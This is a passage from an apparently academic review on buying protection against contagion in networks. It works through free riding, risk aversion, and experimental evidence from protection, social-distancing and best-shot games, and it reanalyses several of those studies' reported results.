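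The result applies only to equilibria with at least one link and one immunised agent. If a link costs more than the benefit of reaching one other agent, a network with no links is also an equilibrium, and its welfare grows only in proportion to *n*. Doubez and colleagues also construct an attacker that reduces welfare to that level even in the equilibria their main result covers. They point out that the *n*² term comes from counting the benefits of connection. When these benefits are this large, even considerable waste on protection makes little difference to total welfare, so the result does not mean that selfish agents protect themselves almost perfectly.

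In one of their examples, which has 25 agents and an attacker that wants to minimise welfare, an immunised agent pays to divert an attack. The attacker plans to destroy a single agent that connects this buyer to most of the agents that buyer can reach. The buyer adds a link to a group of seven unprotected agents, which makes that group the more attractive target. The attacker then destroys all seven, including the one the buyer linked to, and the buyer can reach 11 agents instead of 2.

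The link is worth buying for the buyer at any price below 9. But it raises the group's total benefit from connections by only 4, from 166 to 170, so at a price of 8 the buyer gains 1 while the group loses 4.

### Players who assume the worst

In equilibrium, players buy less protection because they correctly expect others to buy it. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests …?*, compare such players with players who assume the worst. Two players share a system that is safe if at least one player's protective measure works. Each chooses the probability *x* that their own measure works, at a cost of *cx*²/2, and receives *V* if the system is safe.

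A player who prepares for the worst case, in which the other does nothing, chooses *x* = *V*/*c*, up to a maximum of 1. In the symmetric equilibrium, each player chooses only *V*/(*V* + *c*), because each relies partly on the other. If *c* is 100, the payoffs are as follows.

| Value of a safe system | Equilibrium players choose | Payoff to each | Worst-case players choose | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
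| 50 | 33% | 22.2 | 50% | 25.0 |
| 90 | 47% | 53.9 | 90% | 48.6 |

At a value of 50, two pessimists achieve the highest possible total payoff, because their mistaken beliefs exactly offset the incentive to free ride. At 90, they pay for two measures when either alone would probably have been enough. Hargreaves Heap and Seven show that worst-case players do better than equilibrium players when *V*/*c* is below about 0.78, and worse when it is above that.

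Pessimism helps here only if both players share it. Suppose a safe system is worth 50, and a pessimist, who plans for the worst case, meets a player who chooses the equilibrium level of 33%. The pessimist earns 20.8 and the other player earns 27.8. The pessimist would have earned more by expecting some help, and the other player benefits from protection that the pessimist bought.

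## Buying with and without spillovers: a six-person network experiment

An experimenter can remove the spillovers to test whether abstainers would buy protection if their neighbours' purchases didn't make them safer. Cerrone and colleagues had 150 people play a protection game for 20 rounds. In ten rounds each purchase also made other players safer, and in the other ten it protected only the buyer. Some people started with spillovers and others without.

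### Red, brown and green balls

The participants played in fixed groups of six at the Nuffield Centre for Experimental Social Sciences. In each group, two players had one link, two had two links and two had three. Everyone began each round with 150 units of an experimental currency and risked losing 100 of them. Protection cost 32 units. At the end, the experimenters paid everyone for one randomly chosen round from each set of ten, at 25 units to the pound, so a loss in a chosen round cost £4 and protection cost £1.28.

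A box of 100 balls represented each player's risk. At the end of the round, a ball was drawn from each box, and the player lost 100 if it was red or brown and nothing if it was green. Every box started with 25 brown balls, plus 15 red balls for each of the player's links, and the rest were green. A player with three links therefore started with 45 red balls and 25 brown ones, a 70% chance of losing. The instructions used neutral language, calling protection "token X".

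Without spillovers, buying protection turned 10 of the buyer's red balls green for each link. With spillovers, it did the same for the buyer, and it also turned 10 red balls green for each neighbour who had not bought and 5 brown balls green for each of the other five players, neighbour or not.

After each round, players saw what everyone had chosen and how many red and brown balls were in each box. The instructions do not list the result of the draw in this feedback, so reactions to good and bad luck like those in Shafran's experiment probably played little part here.

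### What a purchase was worth

Each red or brown ball adds one percentage point to the chance of losing 100, so turning one green is worth 1 on average. Without spillovers, protection is worth 10 per link. With spillovers, each neighbour who buys already removes 10 red balls for a player who abstains, so protection is worth only 10 per unprotected neighbour. Brown balls don't affect this value because a player's own purchase doesn't change them.

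Purchases are therefore strategic substitutes when there are spillovers. But protection costs 32 and is never worth more than 30 to the buyer, so a selfish, risk-neutral player would not buy it in either treatment, whatever the others do.

| Links | Chance of loss without buying | Chance of loss after buying | Value to the buyer | Buyer's average net loss | Value to the other five, with spillovers |
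|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 10 | 22 | 35 |
| 2 | 55% | 35% | 20 | 12 | 45 |
| 3 | 70% | 40% | 30 | 2 | 55 |

The table assumes that nobody else has bought. The last column is 25 for the brown balls (5 for each of the five others) plus 10 for each neighbour. Including the buyer's own benefit, a purchase is worth 25 plus 20 per unprotected neighbour to the group. This comes to 45 with one unprotected neighbour, which is more than the price, but only 25 with none, so the group loses 7.

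Every link with a buyer at one end or both saves the group 20, because the players at both ends lose 10 red balls each. Apart from these savings, each purchase costs the group 7, the price of 32 minus the 25 that the brown balls are worth. The group therefore does best with the smallest set of buyers that touches all six links. Together, the two players with three links touch all six if they are not neighbours. If they are neighbours, they touch only five, and the group needs a third buyer.

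In either case no two abstainers are neighbours, so the abstainers form an independent set, as in the contagion example with a price of 150. Compared with nobody buying, the group gains 106 with two buyers, or 99 if it needs three. It gains 78 if all six buy, so universal protection is better than none but wasteful.

Even the buyers can gain from the best arrangement. If the two three-link players are not neighbours and both buy, each has an average cost of 67 (32 for protection and 35 in expected losses), compared with 70 if nobody buys. Either could lower this to 65 by not buying, but that would cost the rest of the group 55. The saving is worth only 8 pence to the player who abstains, yet it is enough to undo the arrangement if both are selfish and calculate correctly.

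Selfish, risk-neutral players never buy in this game, so free riding can occur only if players have some other reason to buy. Suppose that protection gives a three-link player peace of mind worth 10. Protection is then worth 40 to that player if no neighbour has bought and 30 if one has. With spillovers, the player buys at the price of 32 in the first case and free rides in the second. Without spillovers, the player always buys. Comparing the two treatments can therefore reveal free riding if people have such reasons to buy and the spillovers do not give them new ones.

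### Why caution need not explain the purchases

People bought protection in 57% of their decisions without spillovers, even though every purchase lost money on average. Risk aversion doesn't easily explain this, because paying for protection makes the worst outcome worse. A player who abstains ends the round with 150 or 50, while one who buys ends it with 118 or 18.

Economists often model a risk-averse person as someone who maximises the average logarithm of their payoff, which gives extra weight to outcomes that leave little money. For a three-link player without spillovers, that average is

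0.7 × ln 50 + 0.3 × ln 150 ≈ 4.24

if the player abstains, and

0.4 × ln 18 + 0.6 × ln 118 ≈ 4.02

if the player buys. This cautious player should abstain, and would pay at most about 22 for protection, whereas a risk-neutral one would pay up to 30. At a price of 25, the cautious player would turn down a purchase that saved 5 on average. *The Family of Alpha,[a,b] Stochastic Orders* (2019) gives general conditions under which people prefer less protection even though more would pay for itself on average.

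The result surprises people because they expect protection to work like insurance. Insurance moves money from the good outcome to the bad one, but protection costs the same in both, so the gap between them stays at 100. Peter (2024), in *The economics of self-protection*, traces the puzzle to a short 1985 note by Georges Dionne and Louis Eeckhoudt, who showed that greater risk aversion may lead people to protect themselves less.

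Peter's example is close to the experiment. Someone with 200 can pay 30 to cut the chance of losing 100 from 65% to 35%. Paying leaves the average payoff and its variance, a standard measure of spread, unchanged. But it changes the less likely outcome from avoiding the loss to paying 30 and still losing 100.

Whether people accept this trade depends on their prudence, or downside risk aversion. Prudent people would rather face an added risk when they are well off than when they are badly off, so they refuse it. A three-link player in the experiment faced the same odds, at a price of 32, whenever there were spillovers and the only other buyer was not a neighbour.

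The starting risk also matters. *Prevention and precaution*, by Courbage, Rey and Treich, reports that for one simple type of preference, in which prudence plays no part, greater risk aversion raises spending on protection if the chance of loss starts below 50% and lowers it if the chance starts above 50%. The variance of a loss is greatest when its chance is 50%. Protection cuts a three-link player's chance of loss from 70% to 40%, which is closer to 50%, so the variance rises. It cuts a one-link player's chance from 40% to 30%, so the variance falls, but that player pays 32 for a benefit of 10.

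In the treatment without spillovers, standard theory implies that nobody who is both risk-averse and prudent should buy protection at these payoffs, whether they have one, two or three links. A risk-averse person who is not prudent might buy it. For example, someone who places no value on money beyond 118 would buy with three links, because they lose nothing they value by paying 32 in the good outcome.

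Timing can reverse the effect of prudence. Courbage and colleagues describe work by Mario Menegatti in which people pay for protection in one period and face the risk in the next. Prudent people then buy more protection, because they want to be richer when they face the risk and protection raises their expected wealth then. In the experiment, though, the payment and the possible loss fell in the same round.

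The usual errors in judging probabilities would not lead people to buy protection either. Peter reports Han Bleichrodt's argument that people protect themselves too little because they are insensitive to differences in likelihood. Someone who treats 70% and 40% as more alike than they are will see less reason to pay to move from one to the other.

### Other reasons to pay

A small mistake could explain why three-link players bought protection. A purchase cost them 2 on average, so even a slight liking for safety could tip the decision. Small mistakes are a poor explanation for purchases by one-link players, who gave up 22 on average for protection worth 10. One-link players bought less often than the others, as the next section describes, but their purchases were not rare.

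The way the game displayed risk may have made protection look better than it was. In every position, protection cut the buyer's red balls by two-thirds (from 15 to 5, 30 to 10 or 45 to 15). Players who thought in proportions and overlooked the brown balls could have thought it highly effective everywhere. Some may also have felt they ought to do something about the risk, and buying protection was their only option. Cerrone and colleagues did not test either possibility.

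With spillovers, people who care about others have a further reason to buy. If no neighbour has bought, a three-link player who buys gives the others 55 at a net personal cost of 2. Buying is then worthwhile if the player values a gain to the others at least 4% as much as an equal gain to themselves. The threshold is 27% for a two-link player and 63% for a one-link player.

Players may also buy because others do. The groups stayed together and everyone saw everyone else's choices, so players could reward a purchase by buying in the next round. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025), a study of public goods experiments with 2,591 people in 134 Honduran villages, describes earlier evidence that such reciprocity sustains cooperation in groups with many conditional cooperators, who contribute if others do. In groups where selfish people dominate, each refusal to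 contribute encourages others to refuse.

If a group contains both conditional cooperators and free riders, a neighbour's purchase can lead a conditional cooperator to buy and a free rider to abstain, so the overall share of people who don't buy may hardly change.

### Who abstained, and when

Over all rounds, players abstained in 42.7% of decisions without spillovers and 53.9% with them. The gap of 11 percentage points is in the direction free riding would produce, and Cerrone and colleagues conclude that it indicates "some level of free riding". But it also reflects the order of play. Of the 150 people, 102 played with spillovers first and only 48 without them first. About two-thirds of the decisions without spillovers therefore came from people who had already played ten rounds, compared with one-third of the decisions with spillovers.

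| No-buy share | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 11–20 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without spillovers | 54.4% (48 people) | 37.2% (102 people) | 42.7% |
| With spillovers | 53.7% (102 people) | 54.2% (48 people) | 53.9% |

In rounds 1–10, when nobody had experienced the other treatment, players abstained almost equally often with and without spillovers. In rounds 11–20, the second half of the sessions, they abstained 17 percentage points more often with spillovers, which accounts for all of the overall gap.

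The same people's behaviour before and after the switch also depended on the order:

- The 48 people who began without spillovers abstained in 54.4% of decisions, and in 54.2% once their purchases affected one another. This difference is far too small to be statistically significant.
- The 102 people who began with spillovers abstained in 53.7% of decisions, and in only 37.2% once the spillovers stopped. This fall of 16.5 points is highly significant.

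The overall gap is the average of these two changes, weighted by the number of people in each order. Weighting the two orders equally shrinks the gap from 11 points to about 8, but does not explain why the results differ so much between them.

### Why order might matter

Free riding can account for the fall among those who began with spillovers. Some abstained while others' purchases helped them, then began to buy when that help ended. They would easily have noticed the change in their own risk. With spillovers, a three-link player who abstains while one neighbour and one other person buy has 35 red balls and 15 brown ones, which give a 50% chance of loss. Once the spillovers stop, an abstainer in that position has a 70% chance of loss, and the value of protection rises from 20 to 30.

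But the same reasoning predicts that people who begin without spillovers will buy less when the spillovers start, and they did not. Concern for others might have offset the temptation to free ride, since their purchases now benefited the whole group. If so, the two motives happened to cancel almost exactly when spillovers came second, while free riding clearly outweighed concern for others when spillovers came first.

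Practice alone does not explain the pattern. If people simply bought more as they got used to the game, the no-buy share with spillovers would also have been lower in rounds 11–20 than in rounds 1–10, but it was about the same. Habit does not explain the pattern either, because people started buying more instead of continuing to abstain about 54% of the time.

Cerrone and colleagues suggest that experiencing spillovers can influence behaviour even after the spillovers have gone. After ten rounds in which purchases helped everyone, people may have come to see buying as the right thing to do, or become more aware of how much safer protection made them. This effect would have to be stronger once the spillovers had ended than while they lasted, which is possible if the temptation to free ride had been holding people back from buying.

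A less interesting explanation is that the groups differed by chance. The four shares fit exactly if spillovers raise abstention by about 8 points, ten rounds of experience lower it by about 8, and the people who began with spillovers were about 9 points less inclined to abstain from the outset. With only 8 groups in one order and 17 in the other, a difference of that size could arise by chance. The difference would also hide the effect of spillovers in rounds 1–10, making the two treatments look alike.

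The comparison in rounds 1–10 is the cleanest, because no earlier treatment can have affected it, but it is imprecise. Judging by the reported significance test, its margin of error is roughly 13 points either way. The data from those rounds are compatible both with no effect of spillovers and with an increase in abstention as large as the overall gap of 11 points.

### The first round

In round 1, people bought more when their purchases helped others. Of those who began with spillovers, 43.1% did not buy, compared with 56.3% of those who began without. Players had not yet seen anyone's choice, so they could free ride only on purchases they expected. The 13-point difference could be due to chance, but it suggests concern for others rather than free riding.

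The first-round gap did not last. Based on the counts of decisions, the no-buy share in rounds 2–10 averaged about 55% with spillovers and 54% without. Abstention had risen by about 12 points from its first-round level with spillovers and had hardly changed without them.

The rise in abstention with spillovers could have come from free riders, who would have stopped buying when they saw that their neighbours had bought, or from conditional cooperators, who would have stopped when they saw that others had not. The no-buy shares cannot distinguish between the two. Cerrone and colleagues also asked players to guess the others' decisions in each round. Those guesses would show whether abstainers were counting on their neighbours to buy, but the paper does not report an analysis of them.

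### How much of the abstention was free riding?

The strongest evidence comes from the 102 people who lost the spillovers. Their no-buy share fell from 53.7% to 37.2%, a net drop of about three in ten abstentions. If free riding explains the whole drop, about 70% of abstentions still had another cause, since that many remained when there was nobody to free ride on. Protection was always worth less than its price, which is enough to explain them.

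Free riding may have been more common than the net change implies. Some people probably bought with spillovers because they wanted to help the group, and had less reason to buy once the spillovers were removed. Each of them who stopped would have cancelled out a free rider who started buying. But the 48 people who played in the opposite order showed no sign of free riding. The average effect across the two orders, about 8 points, is a reasonable central estimate, but the experiment is compatible with anything from almost no effect to about twice that.

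The no-buy share is also a poor measure of how well the groups did. With spillovers, an average of 2.8 of the six players bought protection each round, and the best arrangement needs only two or three buyers. Without spillovers, an average of 3.4 bought, though the group would have had more money on average if nobody had bought. Groups with spillovers therefore bought about the right amount of protection, but they could still fall well short of the best outcome if the wrong players bought it. Two buyers with one link each touch at most two of the six links, while two buyers with three links each touch at least five.

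## How purchases vary with the number of links in experiments

In Cerrone and colleagues' six-person groups, the players with three links could help others most by buying protection, and they bought it most often.

| Links | No-buy share without spillovers | No-buy share with spillovers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.4% | 68.2% | 7.8 points |
| 2 | 41.4% | 55.2% | 13.8 points |
| 3 | 26.2% | 38.2% | 12.0 points |

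The no-buy share falls by 30 percentage points between one link and three with spillovers, and by 34 points without spillovers, when nobody's purchase affects anyone else. The fall with spillovers is consistent with Leduc and Momot's prediction that well-connected agents buy total protection, but it isn't clear support because the share falls about as much without them.

Each extra link raised a player's starting risk and the amount of that risk that protection removed, while the price stayed the same. A link also added a neighbour whose protection could help the player, but only in the treatment with spillovers. The treatment without spillovers is therefore the control, and it shows that purchases varied with the number of links mostly because players responded to the risk and to how much of it they could remove for the price.

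Free riding should flatten the slope. With spillovers, players bought protection in 46% of decisions. If a player's neighbours buy at that rate, the player's own protection is worth about 5 instead of 10 with one link, and about 16 instead of 30 with three. The difference in value between the two positions shrinks by almost half, but the slope fell only from 34 points to 30. Concern for others may have kept it steep, since a purchase by a three-link player helps the others most.

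### Is free riding strongest at three links?

Cerrone and colleagues conclude that spillovers led people to abstain, "especially for subjects with three links". In the table, however, the gap between the shares who did not buy with and without spillovers is widest at two links. The effect is largest at three links only when measured as the relative increase in the share who did not buy, which was 46% at three links, 33% at two and 13% at one. When measured as the relative fall in the share who bought, the effect is smallest at three links (16%, against 24% at two and 20% at one).

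The answer also depends on which players one compares. The next table shows how many percentage points higher the no-buy share was with spillovers than without.

| Links | Different people, rounds 1–10 | Different people, rounds 11–20 | Same people, spillovers first | Same people, spillovers second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −14 | +23 | +13 | −4 |
| 2 | +4 | +23 | +14 | +13 |
| 3 | +8 | +5 | +22 | −10 |

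Only the three differences for people who began with spillovers are statistically significant at the 5% level. The largest, 22 points at three links, is the best support for the remark. But judging by the reported tests, the gap of 8 or 9 points between it and the differences at the other positions could easily be due to chance. Among people who had spillovers second, three-link players abstained less with spillovers than without. That order had only 16 people in each position, so its figures are very imprecise.

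The remark better fits versions of the game that also offered an inferior form of protection, which the next section describes. In those versions, the gap was 10 points at one link, 8 at two and 14 at three.

Among players who began with spillovers, those with three links account for nearly all of the early rise in abstention. Only 5 of these 34 players (15%) abstained in round 1, but over the next nine rounds the group abstained in 47% of its decisions. The rate stayed at 65% for one-link players and rose from 50% to 53% for two-link players. Three-link players who began without spillovers showed no such change.

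Free riding would explain this, because these players had the most neighbours to rely on. But the same players may equally have felt let down. Most of them paid at first for protection that mainly benefited others, and then saw that most one-link players were not paying.

### Distancing on a star and in a complete network

Gallo, Halatova and Langtry, in *Fines and progressive ideology promote social distancing*, varied the network. They recruited 400 US residents online in May 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19, and put them in groups of five. Half the groups played on a star network and half on a complete network. Players took new random positions in each round and never learned what the others had chosen.

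In each round, a player could pay 35 points to practise social distancing. The computer then picked one player at random as the first case. That player was certain to fall ill if not distancing and had a 50% chance of falling ill otherwise. The disease spread along links between players who were not distancing, with 15% probability per link in half the groups and 65% in the other half. Healthy players received 100 points and infected players nothing. Distancing was therefore a form of total protection that removed all the contagion risk and half the direct risk.

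The table compares the best choices for selfish, risk-neutral players with what people did in the last ten of the 20 opening rounds. The observed shares are approximate.

| Contagion | Position | Value of distancing if nobody else does | Selfish equilibrium | Best for the group | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Centre of star | 22 | 0% | 100% | 73% |
| 15% | Outer player | 14 | 0% | 0% | 46% |
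| 15% | Complete network | 28 | 0% | 40% | 62% |
| 65% | Centre of star | 62 | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| 65% | Outer player | 48 | 0% | 0% | 56% |
| 65% | Complete network | 87 | 60% | 80% | 71% |

After adjusting for personal characteristics, Gallo and colleagues estimate that being at the centre raised the probability of distancing by about 8 percentage points compared with being in the complete network, while being an outer player lowered it by 22. High contagion raised it by 18. The directions of these effects agree with the theory of total protection, in which exposed and well-connected agents buy protection.

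The levels of distancing do not match the selfish prediction. At 15% contagion, distancing was never worth its price to a selfish player, yet most people distanced. At 65%, a selfish outer player should free ride on the centre, because distancing costs 35 and is worth 48 if nobody else distances but only 10 if the centre does. The centre distanced often enough that distancing was worth about 14 on average to an outer player, yet more than half of the outer players paid for it. Gallo and colleagues report that distancing exceeded the selfish prediction in every treatment. That is true of whole groups, but at 65% contagion the centre distanced about 18 points less than predicted.

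Concern for others explains part of the excess. In a separate task, participants divided money between themselves and someone else, and the 58% classed as prosocial from their choices were about 20 percentage points more likely to distance. People also seem to have brought their real-life views into the game, whose instructions named COVID-19 and described its symptoms. Conservative participants distanced less than progressive ones, although political views did not affect the payoffs.

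Caution mattered less, though the more cautious participants did distance more, by roughly 10 points. Gallo and colleagues' argument that risk aversion can only increase distancing is too strong, because distancing lowers the worst possible result of a round from zero to −35.

### Why the centre distanced more than equally connected players

The centre of the star had four links, like everyone in the complete network, but distanced about 10 percentage points more often. The risk of infection if nobody distanced does not explain this. At 65% contagion, that risk would be 72% for the centre and 97% for a player in the complete network, because the disease can also reach that player by indirect routes.

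Gallo and colleagues suggest that players at the centre wanted to protect the group, or that they expected the outer players not to distance and so protected themselves. The experiment was not designed to separate these motives, but under its payoffs both gave the centre more reason to distance than a player in the complete network had. Given how often the others actually distanced, distancing at 65% contagion was worth about 33 points to the centre and 28 to a player in the complete network. It saved the other players a total of over 40 points when the centre distanced and about 20 when a player in the complete network did.

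At 15% contagion, the stakes were similar for the centre of a star and a player in the complete network. Distancing was worth about 16 to the centre and 15 to the player in the complete network, and it saved the others about 8 and 6 respectively. Yet behaviour differed as much as it did when the stakes were further apart, so some of the difference probably has little to do with the stakes. Players may have felt responsible because they saw themselves in the middle of the diagram. Players on a star also moved between the centre and the outer positions, so they could compare the two, which was impossible in the complete network.

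### The fine and the video

After the first 20 rounds, each group played 20 more with either a fine or a video. Players who did not distance were fined 15 points, which in effect cut the price of distancing from 35 points to 20. If players are selfish, the fine is enough to make the best arrangement for the group an equilibrium in both networks and at both levels of contagion. The three-minute video explained how failing to distance could harm others, and should not affect selfish players.

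| | Effect of the fine | Effect of the video |
|---|---|---|
| 15% contagion | +5 points | 0 |
| 65% contagion | +9 points | +7 points |
| Centre of star | +9 points | +1 point |
| Outer players | +7 points | +4 points |
| Complete network | +7 points | +4 points |

Averaged over everyone, the adjusted estimates are about 8 points for the fine and 4 for the video. The fine's effect is more reliable, since the video's disappears in some versions of the analysis. The video worked only where the disease spread easily, which is also where distancing helped other people most.

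These figures compare each group with its own earlier rounds. Every group received either the fine or the video, so there is no control group to show how behaviour would have changed without them. Distancing rose only about 3 points more with the fine than with the video, and that difference may be due to chance. Afterwards, 82% of participants agreed that messages like the video were effective, while 47% said the same of fines.

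Players sometimes distanced more than was best for the group. In the complete network at 15% contagion, 62% distanced before the fine, although 40% would have been best. The fine also increased distancing among outer players, whose distancing cost the group more than it saved. A fine that would correct the behaviour of selfish players can therefore push people who already protect others even further past the optimum.

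### When links bring help and no danger

In both of these experiments, purchases rose with the number of links, but links exposed players to harm. Charness, Feri and colleagues (2014), in *Experimental Games on Networks*, tested the best-shot game that Galeotti and colleagues analysed, in which links only help players. Players received 100 if they or at least one neighbour were active, and being active cost 50. Being active could represent buying a product that neighbours can share.

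Their three experiments had 580 participants. In the first, 240 students at the University of Innsbruck played 40 rounds in groups of five whose members changed each round. Some groups played the best-shot game and others a game of strategic complements. There were three possible networks, one with an extra link. In some sessions, players knew only how many links they had and whether they had a 20% or 80% chance of being in this denser network. The table gives the share of best-shot players who were inactive, which corresponds to the no-buy share.

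| Links | Denser network 20% likely | Denser network 80% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2% | 7.1% |
| 2 | 71.8% | 40.5% |
| 3 | 98.9% | 89.9% |

The slope is the opposite of that in the protection experiments, as the theory predicts. The theory also explains why two-link players changed their behaviour. Being active costs 50. When the denser network is unlikely, two-link players have a one-third probability of having no active neighbour in equilibrium, so activity is worth 33 to them and they should abstain. When the denser network is likely, their neighbours tend to be three-link players, who free ride. The probability of having no active neighbour rises to two-thirds, so activity is worth 67 and they should be active.

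Charness and colleagues found that players who knew the whole network settled on an equilibrium with three providers, although another equilibrium, with two, would have given the group more points in total (400 rather than 350). The two best-connected players free rode, and 87.6% of choices fitted this equilibrium. Whole groups matched it in 37% of cases in the first 20 rounds and 68% in the last 20. Groups in Rosenkranz and Weitzel's similar game rarely reached an equilibrium, probably because players had many more than two options. In both games, though, people with fewer links contributed more.

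The experiments support both of the opposite predictions about links, each in a different kind of game. The best-shot results come close to the sharp threshold that theory predicts, with nearly all one-link players active and hardly any three-link players. In the protection experiments, purchases change only gradually with the number of links. Incentives may account for much of this difference. A one-link player who wrongly abstained in the best-shot game usually lost a lot, whereas a three-link player who bought in Cerrone and colleagues' game lost only 2 on average.

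These experiments do not test the theory's further prediction that well-connected agents are the least likely to buy direct-risk protection. Charness and colleagues included a game of strategic complements, in which inactive players received a safe 50 and active players received 33.33 for each active neighbour. When the denser network was 80% likely, 2% of players with one link were active, compared with 31% of those with two and 51% of those with three. But inactive neighbours did no harm in that game, so an extra link could only make activity more attractive, whereas an extra neighbour adds a danger that direct-risk protection does not stop.

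In that game, coordination could also be fragile when players were unsure of the network. When players knew they were in the denser network, about three-quarters of those with two or three links were active, and this share stayed steady. When they were only 95% sure, average activity was similar but declined over the session.

People who know little about the network may also judge everyone by their neighbours. In *The friendship paradox* (Charness, Feri and colleagues, 2026), 320 people played another game of complements in networks of 20, with one to four links each. The best choice rose with a player's own number of links and with the average choice of everyone else. Some players saw only the past choices of their neighbours, who tended to be well connected and to choose high numbers. These players chose higher numbers than players who saw everyone's choices, although all of them knew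 the network's structure and could have corrected for the bias. The error lasted for all 30 rounds, even among people who spent ten of them in a different position.

Nobody in that game bought protection. The same habit should do less harm there because contagion risk comes through neighbours, whose choices therefore matter more to a buyer than the population average.

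## The option to buy nothing and what else is on offer

In Cerrone and colleagues' game with spillovers, a player who buys nothing can still end up well protected by the others' purchases. A player with three links starts with a 70% chance of loss. If the other five players all buy protection, that chance falls to 15%, and the player's own purchase would not lower it further.

How tempting it is to buy nothing depends on the other options. An inferior product might make the original protection look better by comparison. A private remedy helps only the person who pays for it, but it lets people look after themselves without relying on their neighbours. A rule that everyone must buy removes the option to abstain.

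### Adding an inferior product

People sometimes become more likely to choose a product when a clearly worse version is offered beside it. This is called the decoy effect, and Cerrone and colleagues tested whether it could increase protection. In their example, few people wear masks during a virus outbreak, and adding a less comfortable face shield to the options might make masks more appealing.

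The decoy effect violates the regularity axiom, under which adding an option to a menu cannot make people more likely to choose any existing option. If 46% of people buy a token when the only alternative is to buy nothing, no more than 46% should buy that token once a second token is available. A fall in the share who buy nothing does not by itself violate the axiom, because a new option can draw people away from any of the old ones.

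Another 138 people played the game with two tokens on offer. Token X was the original protection. Token Y cost 42 instead of 32 and turned only 8 of the buyer's red balls green per link, instead of 10. With spillovers, token Y also did less than token X for neighbours' red balls and no more for anyone's brown ones, so it was the worse choice even for someone who wanted to help the group.

| | No-buy share, X only | No-buy share, X and Y | Token X share, X only | Token X share, X and Y | Token Y share |
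|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rounds, no spillovers | 42.7% | 35.4% | 57.3% | 58.6% | 5.9% |
| All rounds, spillovers | 53.9% | 45.9% | 46.1% | 45.1% | 9.1% |
| Round 1, no spillovers | 56.3% | 47.9% | 43.7% | 47.9% | 4.2% |
| Round 1, spillovers | 43.1% | 40.0% | 56.9% | 43.3% | 16.7% |

Over all rounds, fewer people went without protection when token Y was available, but the evidence for this is modest. If token Y had no effect, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise 18% of the time without spillovers and 9% of the time with them. Cerrone and colleagues predicted a fall, so they used one-sided tests, which halve these figures and make only the fall with spillovers significant at the 5% level.

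Token X's share rose by about one percentage point without spillovers and fell by one with them, and chance could easily produce either change. The results therefore give no sign that people violated the regularity axiom. Token Y accounted for almost all of the net increase in purchases.

In their abstract and introduction, Cerrone and colleagues write that the inferior option, token Y, made people more likely to choose the better one, token X, in early decisions, both with and without spillovers. Their tables do not support this. In round 1 without spillovers, 23 of 48 people chose token X when token Y was available and 21 of 48 when it was not. With spillovers, token X's share fell from 56.9% to 43.3% when token Y was available. They call this fall significant on a one-sided test, but that test was for a change in the opposite direction to the prediction. The two-sided p-value is 6%, just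 above the 5% level.

The fall came entirely from players with three links. In round 1 with spillovers, 29 of 34 bought token X when it was the only token. When token Y was also available, 11 of 30 bought token X, 8 bought token Y and 11 bought nothing.

Careless choices could explain part of the fall in abstention over all rounds. Someone who chooses at random abstains half the time when there are two options and a third of the time when there are three. If every purchase of token Y with spillovers came from people choosing at random, they would account for about 27% of decisions, and the no-buy share would fall by 4.5 points, compared with the actual fall of 8 points.

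The extra purchases were not always good for the group either. With spillovers, token Y costs 42 and is worth 25 to the group plus 16 for each of the buyer's unprotected neighbours, so the group gains only if the buyer has at least two such neighbours. A player with one link who buys it always leaves the group worse off.

Token Y hardly changed how much spillovers discouraged buying. The no-buy share was 10.5 percentage points higher with spillovers than without, compared with 11.2 points in the original game. The puzzling effect of order also appeared again. The 48 people who began without spillovers abstained in 46.9% of decisions, then in 46.7% once spillovers began. The 90 who began with spillovers abstained in 45.4% of decisions, then in 29.3% once spillovers ended. These changes are almost identical to those in the original game, which makes it much less likely that chance differences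 between groups caused the pattern there.

### Why the inferior token sold more with spillovers

Token Y made up 17% of all purchases with spillovers and 9% without. In both orders of play, the same people chose it more often when there were spillovers. The difference was largest for three-link players, who chose it in 13% of decisions with spillovers and 7% without.

Cerrone and colleagues suggest that three-link players needed protection because their risk was high, but chose the worse token because buying protection let all their neighbours free ride. This response is odd given the payoffs. If none of a three-link player's neighbours has bought, choosing token Y instead of token X leaves the player 16 worse off (10 in price and 6 in lost protection) and withholds only 6 from the neighbours. A player who resented free riders could withhold all 55 by abstaining, and would be 2 better off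 on average than with token X.

Confusion seems more likely, because with spillovers players had to work out what each token did to their own red balls, their neighbours' red balls and everyone's brown balls. A neighbour's token X also made up the shortfall in a token Y buyer's own protection, which made token Y's disadvantage harder to see. Token Y's share was highest in round 1, at 16.7%, and averaged about 10% over the next nine rounds. People who had already played ten rounds without spillovers chose it only 5.6% of the time when spillovers were introduced. But confusion cannot fully explain the choice of token Y, because people who moved from the game with spillovers to the simpler one still chose it 7.1% of the time.

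### Adding a private remedy

Backing up a computer's files limits the damage from a virus but, like insurance, does not stop the owner from passing it on. Such a remedy, here called private recovery, has no spillover and leaves the owner with little to gain from the neighbours' protection.

A private remedy can therefore end free riding without making the group better off. In the group of three linked agents from the first section, one agent pays 200 for protection and the other two free ride, each with an expected loss of 190. Suppose private recovery that covers the whole loss becomes available at 195. The buyer switches to it and saves 5. The other two lose the spillover from the buyer's protection, so their expected losses rise to 271 each and they buy recovery too. Free riding ends, but the group's total cost rises from 580 to 585.

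In *Predicted and Observed User Behavior in the Weakest-Link Security Game*, Grossklags, Christin and Chuang studied private recovery in the weakest-link case. Everyone in this game is only as safe as the least protected player, so nobody can free ride. Players choose how much to spend on protection, which blocks a share of attacks, and how much to spend on recovery. In the two main kinds of equilibrium, either everyone protects to the same degree and nobody pays for recovery, or everyone pays for full recovery and nobody protects.

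Suppose that attacks cost each player 300 on average, full protection costs 150 and full recovery costs 200. If everyone blocks 80% of attacks, each player bears 180 (120 for protection and 60 in losses), so recovery is not worth buying. If one player's protection drops to 50%, the others can do no better with protection than match that level. Each would then bear 225, so they all prefer recovery. Players keep buying protection only if everyone blocks more than two-thirds of attacks. If recovery costs no more than protection, it is at least as good even when everyone protects fully.

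Grossklags and colleagues tried the game on seven players at the University of California, Berkeley, in two pairs and one group of three. Protection and recovery cost the same, and attacks came about once every three rounds. The players adjusted two sliders over 150 five-second rounds. They did not know the rules, how many others were playing or what the others did.

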